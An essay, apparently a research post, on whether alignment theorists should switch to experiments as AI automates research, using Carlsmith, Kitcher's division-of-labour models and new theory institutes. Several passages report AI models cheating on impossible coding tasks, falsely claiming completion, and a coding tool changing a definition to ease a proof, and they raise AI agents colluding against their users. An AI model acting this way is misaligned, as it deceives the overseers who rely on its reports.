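Mathematics offers some evidence on both sides. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) reports that a public OpenAI model spent two hours on each of a set of open problems and produced nothing that passed both an automatic checker and an AI judge. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21 of the problems, and the researchers considered ten of them genuine. Better models may not explain the whole difference, since the company may have used far more computing, but an outsider with the public model would have got nothing. But *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that an AI system attempted open problems from mathematicians at ETH Zurich at a cost of only about $213 per problem. If alignment theory is similar, a $20,000 grant would pay for about ninety attempts, though perhaps not with the best model.

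### Trust and Carlsmith's distinction

Haiku, a commenter on Nesov's post, objected that the AI that people want as a research assistant is misaligned and can't be trusted, and that time is better spent on governance. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites evidence of bad behaviour in recent models. In tests on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished.

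How much this matters depends on whether people can check the work. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic worried Wei Dai, distinguished research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof from *conceptual research*, which they can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. He thinks people are fairly good at evaluating the first kind but much worse at evaluating the second, as long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. An untrustworthy AI would find it hard to get a false step past a proof checker, but it might persuade people to accept a subtly bad account of what an agent is.

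Computers can check only some of the claims in theoretical alignment research. For example, a computer could check the theorem that some algorithm posts prices no fast trader can exploit, but not whether being unexploitable is what people should want from a reasoner.

Carlsmith's first goal is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't need major conceptual advances, and would start by automating empirical research. The automated researchers could then test ways of supervising AI on conceptual questions, for example by studying whether systems that behave well where people can check them also behave well where people can't. Starting with empirical research is a reason for the mathematician to move to experiments. But Carlsmith also assumes that getting all the way to safe superintelligence will require more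 conceptual research, and he says automation might fail for lack of data, because alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from and few experts who can give feedback. Unfinished theory could supply some of those examples.

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" more strictly, for the point where people no longer play a meaningful part in making sure the research is safe or good. Nesov's proposal doesn't have to go that far, because a theorist can leave the search to AI and still judge the results herself.

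Some of those judgements may also need people because the answers depend on what people would accept. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith expects advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, but worries more about whether it will be disposed to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse on reflection. For instance, an AI that wants to avoid manipulating people will meet cases too complicated to explain to them, and may find that their answer depends on how it phrases the question. There may be no objectively correct way to extend the concept of manipulation to such cases, only ways that people would or wouldn't accept. Carlsmith doesn't think anyone has to settle the deep questions now, so a theorist needn't leave a finished theory. She could still help by clarifying what people care about in the cases they do understand.

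### Exact problems

A theorist could leave, for example, a precisely stated open problem. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) presents eight such problems, arranged by branch of mathematics, to mathematicians with no experience in AI safety.

The first concerns programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, although they seem likely to wait for each other forever. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so φ is true. The proof system can verify that reasoning, so it proves "if φ is provable, then φ". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this also proves φ.

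This version of FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. If it stops at *k* symbols instead, two copies still cooperate as long as *k* is large enough. Levine asks how large that is, or more precisely, how much longer the shortest proof of φ might be than a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ". If it is only a modest multiple of that length, real AI agents might one day cooperate this way. But they might also use this method to collude against the people they work for.

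Another of the eight problems starts from an experiment. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Levine reduces this to one dimension and has the coin appear in a random place in a fraction ε of the training games. The problem is to calculate the probability that a small trained network follows "go right" when that conflicts with "go to the coin". This turns a vague worry about AI learning the wrong goal into a math problem that a mathematician or an AI system can work on now. Nobody has solved it, even for very small networks.

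AI drafted much of this material. One night in July, while Levine slept, Anthropic's Fable model wrote about 200 pages of open problems. Levine then asked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether each problem was unsolved, clearly stated and plausibly relevant to safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for a larger public collection. While checking them, Sol found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof that length-limited FairBots cooperate. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and a computer has since checked the proof of one version of the theorem.

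So exact problems are no longer scarce, but there is little knowledge of which ones in the 200 pages would make AI safer if solved. For the audit, Levine left even the first pass at that question to a model.

Exact statements can also be subtly wrong. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved problems written for proof checkers, requires people to review any accepted solution, because it is more likely to result from a mistake in the statement than from new mathematics. The system given the Zurich problems misread two of them. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal for writing alignment conjectures in a form that AI could prove later, reports that Anthropic's coding tool sometimes changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. A person can catch this if the statement is short, even when the proof is far too long to read.

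### Criteria and failed attempts

A *criterion for judging answers* specifies what a solution has to do, but not how AI should find it. In logical induction, the criterion is that no fast trader can exploit the prices. Anyone can propose a different algorithm, and a proof can settle whether it qualifies. With a criterion like this, people can check answers to part of a conceptual problem.

A criterion also limits the damage from a bad framework, since AI can abandon the theorist's approach and still meet it. But a bad criterion does harm too. Levine gives the example of a company that wants its recommendations to benefit users, never defines "benefit", and measures how long people stay on the site. Content that makes users angry can then score well. A more capable AI would be better at finding answers that score well without serving the intended goal, so a criterion needs more scrutiny than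 a conjecture does.

A partial criterion is easier to write than a complete one. Suppose a mathematician can't yet define what would happen if a program choosing between five and ten dollars acted differently. She can still list twenty cases in which earlier definitions made the program take the five, and require any new definition to make it take the ten in all of them. AI could then discard most of the bad definitions without her.

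One of Levine's problems is to extend the definition of the learning coefficient, which measures how many nearby settings of a network work almost as well as the current one. The usual definition applies at a minimum of the error, but a network in training can linger at points from which the error could still fall. Levine offers one candidate measure for those points and asks whether it rises at each stage as the error drops. A solver can use that question to test a new definition, but is free to choose a different one from Levine's.

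The third thing to leave is a record of failed approaches and why each one failed. A commenter on Nesov's post thought the most important things to pass on were a way to verify an approach and information about whether it would ultimately work. AI can waste effort just as people do. *ProofCouncil* reports that the system often got stuck repeatedly trying to repair the same flaw in a proof, and a note that the flaw was fatal might have prevented this.

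Still, AI can repeat most failures quickly, as Claude did when it tried 650 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis. The most useful records of failure are therefore about ideas that looked right for a long time. Alex Turner's power-seeking papers are a good example, since the flaw he now sees in them wasn't in the proofs. The theorist's reason for giving up matters too. AI should probably retry an idea that was dropped because the algebra ran to hundreds of pages, but not one that was dropped because the definition allowed absurd answers.

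Of the three, a good criterion seems most valuable for agent foundations, where people often don't know what would count as a solution. It is also the hardest to produce, and the mathematician might spend three years without finding one. The record of failures is worth writing first, because she could finish it in weeks and anyone who later proposes a criterion can test it against her examples. Another exact problem adds least, unless she has good reason to think its answer would change how people build or control AI.

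### What this means for theorists' careers

Nesov's argument is convenient for people who already do theory. Charbel-Raphaël asked whether it was motivated reasoning, and Haiku called it "just cope". It could still be correct, but a theorist who believes it should work differently. Jurkovic pointed out that preparing research for AI implies different priorities from preparing it for human successors. If a theorist cites the hand-off to AI as a reason to stay in theory but keeps writing long proofs for a handful of colleagues, the criticism is reasonable.

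On this argument, a theorist whose main skill is long, difficult proofs has little reason to stay in theory. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten mathematical problems for less than $2,000 each. The main results on those problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. He noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Even so, proofs that AI can produce later at that price are a poor use of a theorist's next three years.

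Theorists who can state problems and judge answers have a better case for staying in theory. Their work can make AI's later research easier to direct and check, and they will still be useful when the results of that research arrive. Jurkovic expected a period when AI agents carry out research well but manage it badly, and companies are eager to hire human experts to supervise many of them. Theorists without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get those jobs. Someone who hopes to supervise AI agents should therefore publish work that experimenters can recognise as useful, and might learn more about the job by working beside experimenters than by staying in a theory group.

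Jurkovic also suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering take little effort. That counts against the mathematician spending a year learning to build large experiments, but not against a partial move in which she would define what an experiment should measure and leave most of the code to AI.

She can also test fairly easily whether her notes help an AI system. She could give the best available model one of her open questions twenty times with her notes and twenty times without, and ask a colleague to rank the answers without knowing which ones used the notes. If the notes make no difference, she has little reason to spend three years adding to them. If they help, she can remove the proofs, the criteria and the failed attempts in turn to see which part helped.

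## The case for keeping a small theory group

A mathematician has to choose how to spend most of her week, but a field with hundreds of researchers can do both theory and experiments. Suppose every theorist correctly concludes that one more person would do more good in experiments. The first few to act on this are right to leave, but if all the theorists leave at once, nobody does theory and the field may be worse off.

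### Kitcher's chemists

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines chemists who all want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can take X-ray images or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

Kitcher, a philosopher, then calculated how such a community should divide itself. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that the better and the worse method would succeed with unlimited people, and suppose that *n* people give a method a chance of

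*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *k* is larger if a few people are enough to get most of what the method offers. If at most one of the methods can work, a community of *N* people does best with

*N*/2 − ln(*p*₁/*p*₂)/(2*k*)

people on the worse method, or nobody if this is negative.

Suppose that 100 researchers choose between experiments, which have a 60% chance of success, and theory, which has a 10% chance. If 14 people are enough to reach half of a method's potential, 32 people should do theory, because with the other 68 doing experiments, one more experimenter would add almost nothing. If it takes 35 people to get halfway, only 5 should do theory, and if it takes 69, nobody should. The case for keeping some researchers on theory therefore depends on how crowded experimental work already is. It is probably more crowded than it was, because thousands of people graduate from fellowships each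 year and there are few supervisors.

Kitcher assumed that the methods' relative chances of success stay the same however much time the community has. People who argue for switching reject this assumption because they think a short deadline hurts theory more than experiments. The 10% should therefore stand for theory's chance of succeeding before powerful AI arrives, which could be far lower on a three-year timeline. Still, with *k* at 0.05, the formula assigns at least one person to theory until that chance falls to about 0.4%.

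Ambition may produce some variety in methods without any planning. If one prize goes to the successful method, and everyone who used that method has an equal chance of winning it, chemists will leave a crowded method for an emptier one. Kitcher found that when a few people are enough to get most of what a method offers, chemists settle roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success, which would put about 14 of the 100 on theory. But this works only if everyone can recognise the right answer. A theorist who finds the right definition of an agent may win nothing, because her colleagues can't tell that it is right.

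Kitcher's historical examples include people who stuck with a theory when most of their colleagues thought it had failed. The geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to show that no force could move a continent, and they turned out to be right. Joseph Priestley kept defending phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, after almost every other chemist had dropped it, and he was wrong. Kitcher thinks both communities were better off for having a few such people.

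### When everyone gives up at once

A field can also lose a good method because its members learn from one another too quickly. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published simulations of this in 2010, and *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) compares them with later models. Each simulated scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and reports the results to colleagues. If the better method has an unlucky start, they may all reasonably abandon it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Communities in which each scientist heard from fewer colleagues were more likely to settle on the better method, but they took longer.

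Suppose a new method works 60% of the time, though nobody knows this, and the usual method works 50% of the time. If the community tries the new method five times and drops it when fewer than half the attempts work, it will drop it 32% of the time. If three groups each make five attempts and decide separately, all three will drop it only 3% of the time. If they pool their fifteen results and decide together, they will drop it 21% of the time.

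Separate groups are also slower to abandon a bad method. If the new method works only 40% of the time, at least one of the three groups keeps using it in 68% of cases, compared with 21% when the groups pool their results.

Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined more than 1,000 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs, but he used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. On the usual account, his study led medical researchers to give up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s, work for which they later won a Nobel Prize.

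Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account against English-language research from the previous decade. They found that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial explanation before Palmer published. They also doubt that history offers many clear cases of scientists going wrong because they shared results too widely. Zollman's mechanism is possible, but his best-known example doesn't show that it happens often.

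The reasons Radomski and colleagues give for the decline are more relevant to alignment. Early supporters of the bacterial explanation had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't reproduce their findings. Doctors also had fairly effective treatments that reduced stomach acid, including an operation to cut the nerve that controls it, so they had less reason to look for a different cause. Alignment theory could decline in the same way, without anyone refuting it, if experimenters keep finding methods that work well enough on current models.

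Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders preserve variety by giving most of their money to the most promising work and reserving smaller amounts for the rest. They prefer this to having scientists communicate less, which wastes good data. Where changing topic is difficult, they suggest long-term grants to protect groups whose work looks less promising. They also think it may be fair to compensate the researchers in these groups, who take a larger risk of having nothing to show for their careers.

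In nearly all the models reviewed, whatever makes a community more likely to reach the right answer also makes it slower to agree. A field that expects powerful AI in three years should therefore want less variety than one that expects it in fifteen.

### Ten theorists in a hundred

A simpler rule than Kitcher's gives a number directly. Suppose that doubling the people on either kind of work adds the same amount of value however many there were before. The value of *t* theorists and *e* experimenters is then

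*w*ₜ ln *t* + *w*ₑ ln *e*,

where the weights *w*ₜ and *w*ₑ add up to 1 and say how much the field cares about each kind of work. One more theorist adds about *w*ₜ/*t*, and one more experimenter adds about *w*ₑ/*e*. The best division makes these equal, so theory's share of the people equals its share of the weight. If theory has 10% of the weight, it gets 10 of 100 researchers. Moving the tenth theorist to experiments would lose 0.0105 and gain 0.0099.

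Theory can deserve a weight of 10% even if it is worthless on short timelines. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a long timeline, on which theory would deserve a third of the weight. Its average weight is then 0.3 × ⅓, or 10%. If AI systems might continue unfinished theory, it also deserves some weight on short timelines, and 5% there would raise the average to 13.5%.

The rule is flawed because it always keeps some theorists, however little weight theory has. This happens because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Adding one to the size of each group before taking the logarithm fixes this. Theory then gets 9 people instead of 10, and nobody if its weight is below about 1%.

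The formula also implies that the first theorist is the most valuable, which may be wrong. A lone theorist has nobody to find the flaws in her definitions, and newcomers can learn from only one person. An alternative assumption is that a theory group below some minimum size produces nothing.

| Theory's weight | Best number of theorists in 100, no minimum | Minimum of 8 | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
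| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| 20% | 19 | 19 | 20 |

If a theory group needs at least eight people to produce anything, the best number of theorists jumps from zero to eight once theory's weight passes about 3.6%. If it needs at least twenty, the jump comes at about 6.8%. Near those thresholds, the field should keep a full group or none. When the minimum is eight and five of eight theorists leave, the remaining three produce no theory, and the field still goes without the experiments they could have run.

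Kitcher found something similar when he assumed that extra people add little until a method has a critical mass. In that case, everyone should use the better method if it could absorb the entire workforce before reaching its full potential. He also found that a large community can get stuck on one method, because one person switching alone can't make the other method worthwhile. Several people have to move together, for example when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the students along. This is a reason for funders to pay for a whole theory group instead of waiting for individuals to apply.

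A theory group can probably be small, and eight people is a reasonable guess at the minimum, given that five wrote the logical induction paper. But theory consists of several subjects, and a specialist in decision theory may be little help to someone studying the geometry of neural networks. Ten theorists spread over four subjects could leave every group too small. Guarding against a shared mistake, as in Zollman's simulations, takes more people, since three independent groups of eight need 24.

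This is less of a problem in a larger field. At a weight of 10%, the rule supports 24 theorists once the field has about 250 people. In a field of 1,000, even a weight of 1% supports nine.

### Neural networks before 2012

Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, are the best-known case of a few groups keeping an unpopular approach alive. *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how Hinton was supported by two Canadian funders, CIFAR and the national research council for science and engineering. CIFAR made him a fellow in 1987, soon after he moved to Toronto from the United States. Many researchers doubted that neural networks would ever be useful, and money for them was sometimes scarce.

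In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains and machines learn, and Hinton led it for ten years. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a competition to identify what was in photographs. The right label was missing from their network's five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, much of AI research had moved to neural networks.

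This is encouraging for anyone who wants to protect a small group, and Hinton's training of the two students shows how such a group can pass on its skills. But the account comes from the funder and leaves out how much CIFAR spent. Researchers in the United States and Europe also worked on neural networks while funding was scarce, so the approach might have survived without Canadian support. The 2012 result also depended on fast graphics processors and more than a million labelled photographs, both produced outside the Toronto group.

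The neural network case also took 25 years, counting from 1987, so it supports keeping theory for long timelines but offers little evidence about the next three years. Neural network researchers could also test their ideas by training a network and counting its mistakes. Few people in agent foundations have a test like that, so the case is a better precedent for unpopular experiments than for theory.

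There is also a selection problem, because people remember the small groups that changed the world and usually forget the ones that failed. Suppose funders give forty obscure groups $10 million each and one succeeds. Looking only at that group, the success seems to have cost $10 million, but the funders spent $400 million, so the success has to be worth at least that much to justify the funding.

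A fairer test would be to list the unpopular research programmes that funders supported in, say, 1990 and count how many have since succeeded. Without that count, the neural network story shows that protecting a small group can work, but not how often it does.

### Easy problems and missing tests

A funder needs to protect theory only if researchers wouldn't do enough of it anyway. Kitcher's ambitious chemists suggest that some would do it, but John Wentworth has argued that the incentives in alignment discourage it. Researchers who pick easy problems get results, which help them get funding and recruit students, while those who pick hard problems usually get nowhere and give up or move to something easier. Over the years, the field fills with people who work on easy problems.

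Suppose that 50 researchers start on easy problems, each with an 80% chance of a result each year, and 50 start on hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Anyone who goes two years without a result leaves. After two years, about 48 of the first group and 5 of the second remain, so the share working on hard problems has dropped from 50% to 9%.

The same thing would happen if the hard problems were unimportant or too poorly defined for anyone to solve. Wentworth's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat the popularity of experiments as evidence of their value, but it doesn't show that theory is valuable.

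Wentworth was more optimistic about recruiting. In his experience, some people, particularly physicists, can make progress on the hard problems once they understand them. One critic replied that physicists make progress because they can use experiments to rule out wrong theories. Where they can't run the experiments, as in string theory, they produce beautiful mathematics and argue for decades about whether it is worth funding. The critic thought agent foundations was in the same position because its models leave out the training data, the architecture and nearly everything else about real AI systems. For every model that captures something important, there may be a great many similar-looking ones that don't. Theorists, too, could then be choosing problems because they are easier to work on, producing precise mathematics while only guessing how it connects to real systems.

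The critic admitted to overstating the case, and experimenters can't avoid conceptual questions. Another participant in the discussion gave the example of detecting deception. A pattern of activity that appears whenever a model deceives someone might also appear when the model is thinking about another person's lies. An experimenter therefore has to decide what would count as the right pattern, which is partly a problem for theory.

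But the critic's main complaint was about tests, and theorists have few answers to that. In a separate exchange, a sceptic asked for a prediction from agent foundations about current or near-future AI. A theorist offered one based on AIXI's rule of giving more weight to shorter programs. The theorist had predicted that ordinary language models, without special training, would be reasonably good at continuing sequences generated by the same rule, and they apparently are.

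This prediction could have failed, but it is weak evidence for the theory. A model that is good at spotting patterns might do well for other reasons, and the theorist called the connection very loose. The next step would be to find a case where the theory predicts one result and a simpler explanation predicts another.

Some theorists already build tests into their work. One group, which takes fellows from MATS, studies when an AI system can prove that its answers are correct. It mostly contributes definitions and constructions, but its papers often pair a theorem with an experiment, and it checks its intuitions on both leading and tiny models. A retained theory group could reasonably work this way where its subject allows experiments. Where it doesn't, as in much of decision theory, a funder has to rely on other theorists' judgement and should probably keep the group smaller.

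### Who works on theory now

Theory organisations rarely publish how many theorists they employ, so their plans and grants are better evidence. Resolution's planned staff of more than 60 includes experimenters and support staff. The Alignment Research Center is small, according to its description for MATS applicants, and wants a systematic theory of how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million in 2024 for a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI. ARIA pays outside teams, so its own staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people do the work.

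The most striking newcomer is the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI). Its scientific director and co-founder, Jacob Tsimerman, is a University of Toronto number theorist who won the Fields Medal in July 2026. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reported that month that he was leaving the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, describes the move as a leave, which would make it easier for him to return.

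MAISI starts with US$10 million from Coefficient Giving. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the people who build the most advanced models. The first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman is particularly interested in how to tell from a network's numbers what it has learned and how it makes decisions. He thinks that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working in that situation. The institute will publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Tsimerman told Be Giant that the institute would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first.

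MAISI's thirty visitors will put in ten person-years over four months, some of it spent learning the subject. Most will presumably then return to their universities. MAISI therefore takes little time to create a reserve of mathematicians who know the problems and could come back if timelines turned out to be long. But visitors can't replace a permanent group, because someone has to remember what they tried after they leave.

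Universities have made smaller efforts. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’* in late 2025. Its organisers, who included Daniel Murfet, wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute but "lack a clear entry point". Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, Vanessa Kosoy gave a long lecture series on mathematical theories of agents, and Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke about the inner workings of real models. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertised two-year fellowships in mathematics for AI safety, at C$70,000 to C$90,000 a year, subject to funding. For someone who expects powerful AI in three years, one fellowship would take up most of the remaining time.

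Theory as a whole is growing and doesn't need emergency grants this year, but the growth is uneven. Tsimerman's main interest, the Fields Institute's fellowships and the Alignment Research Center's programme all concern the mathematics of neural networks. Agent foundations has Resolution's new team and a few smaller efforts. If a group needs a minimum size to be useful, a funder should check each branch separately, because agent foundations could fall below its minimum while the total number of theorists rises.

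### Whether newcomers could take over

Many young mathematicians may soon be looking for other work. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months because of AI. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the share may be higher now. But people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer.

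Mathematicians who expect to leave academia may not all want to work on alignment, but a small theory group needs only a few people. An appealing option is for newcomers to take over theory while experienced theorists, who already understand the safety problems, move to experiments.

Whether that would work depends on which skills a theorist needs. MATS lists a different mentor's requirements for each part of its theory programme, and the agent foundations mentor wants roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". By that formula, someone who scores 5 out of 10 in both (a product of 25) is a better fit than someone who scores 9 in mathematics and 2 in philosophy (a product of 18). The mentor doesn't apply the formula strictly. An excellent mathematician with no philosophical skill could still be acceptable, but might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

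Most newcomers from mathematics departments will be strong at proofs, which AI can now produce easily, but won't yet have learned to tell a good definition of an agent from a bad one. If only a few experienced theorists stay, they should be the ones with good judgement about definitions.

The criterion fits agent foundations better than the rest of theory. The Alignment Research Center asks for a strong mathematical background, and another MATS mentor, who builds simplified models of deep learning, wants people who know the tools of statistical physics. A young mathematician or physicist could become useful sooner in these groups than in agent foundations, because the problems are clearer and theories can be compared with real networks. Experienced theorists could therefore leave these subjects with less harm.

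Even in agent foundations, a few experienced people can support many newcomers. By default, the MATS mentor meets each fellow for an hour a week and the whole group for two more. Supervising five people this way takes seven hours of meetings. Reading their work might double that, which still leaves more than half the week. A group of twelve could therefore have two experienced theorists and ten newcomers.

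The two theorists wouldn't have to give up experiments either. Each could supervise newcomers for two days a week and work with an experimental team for the other three. This would suit a theorist making a partial move to empirical work, but not one who has to retrain from scratch quickly. The experiments might also give the newcomers problems with a clearer connection to real AI.

The mathematician can therefore ask who would do her work if she left. If she mostly proves theorems that others have stated, the field could replace her with a newcomer and an AI system. If younger theorists rely on her to judge which definitions are worth pursuing, and only one or two others could do the same, she should stay at least part-time until someone can take over. A funder who asks her to stay should offer a contract that lasts beyond the date she expects powerful AI to arrive, because she is giving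 up the chance to build a career in experiments while there is still time.
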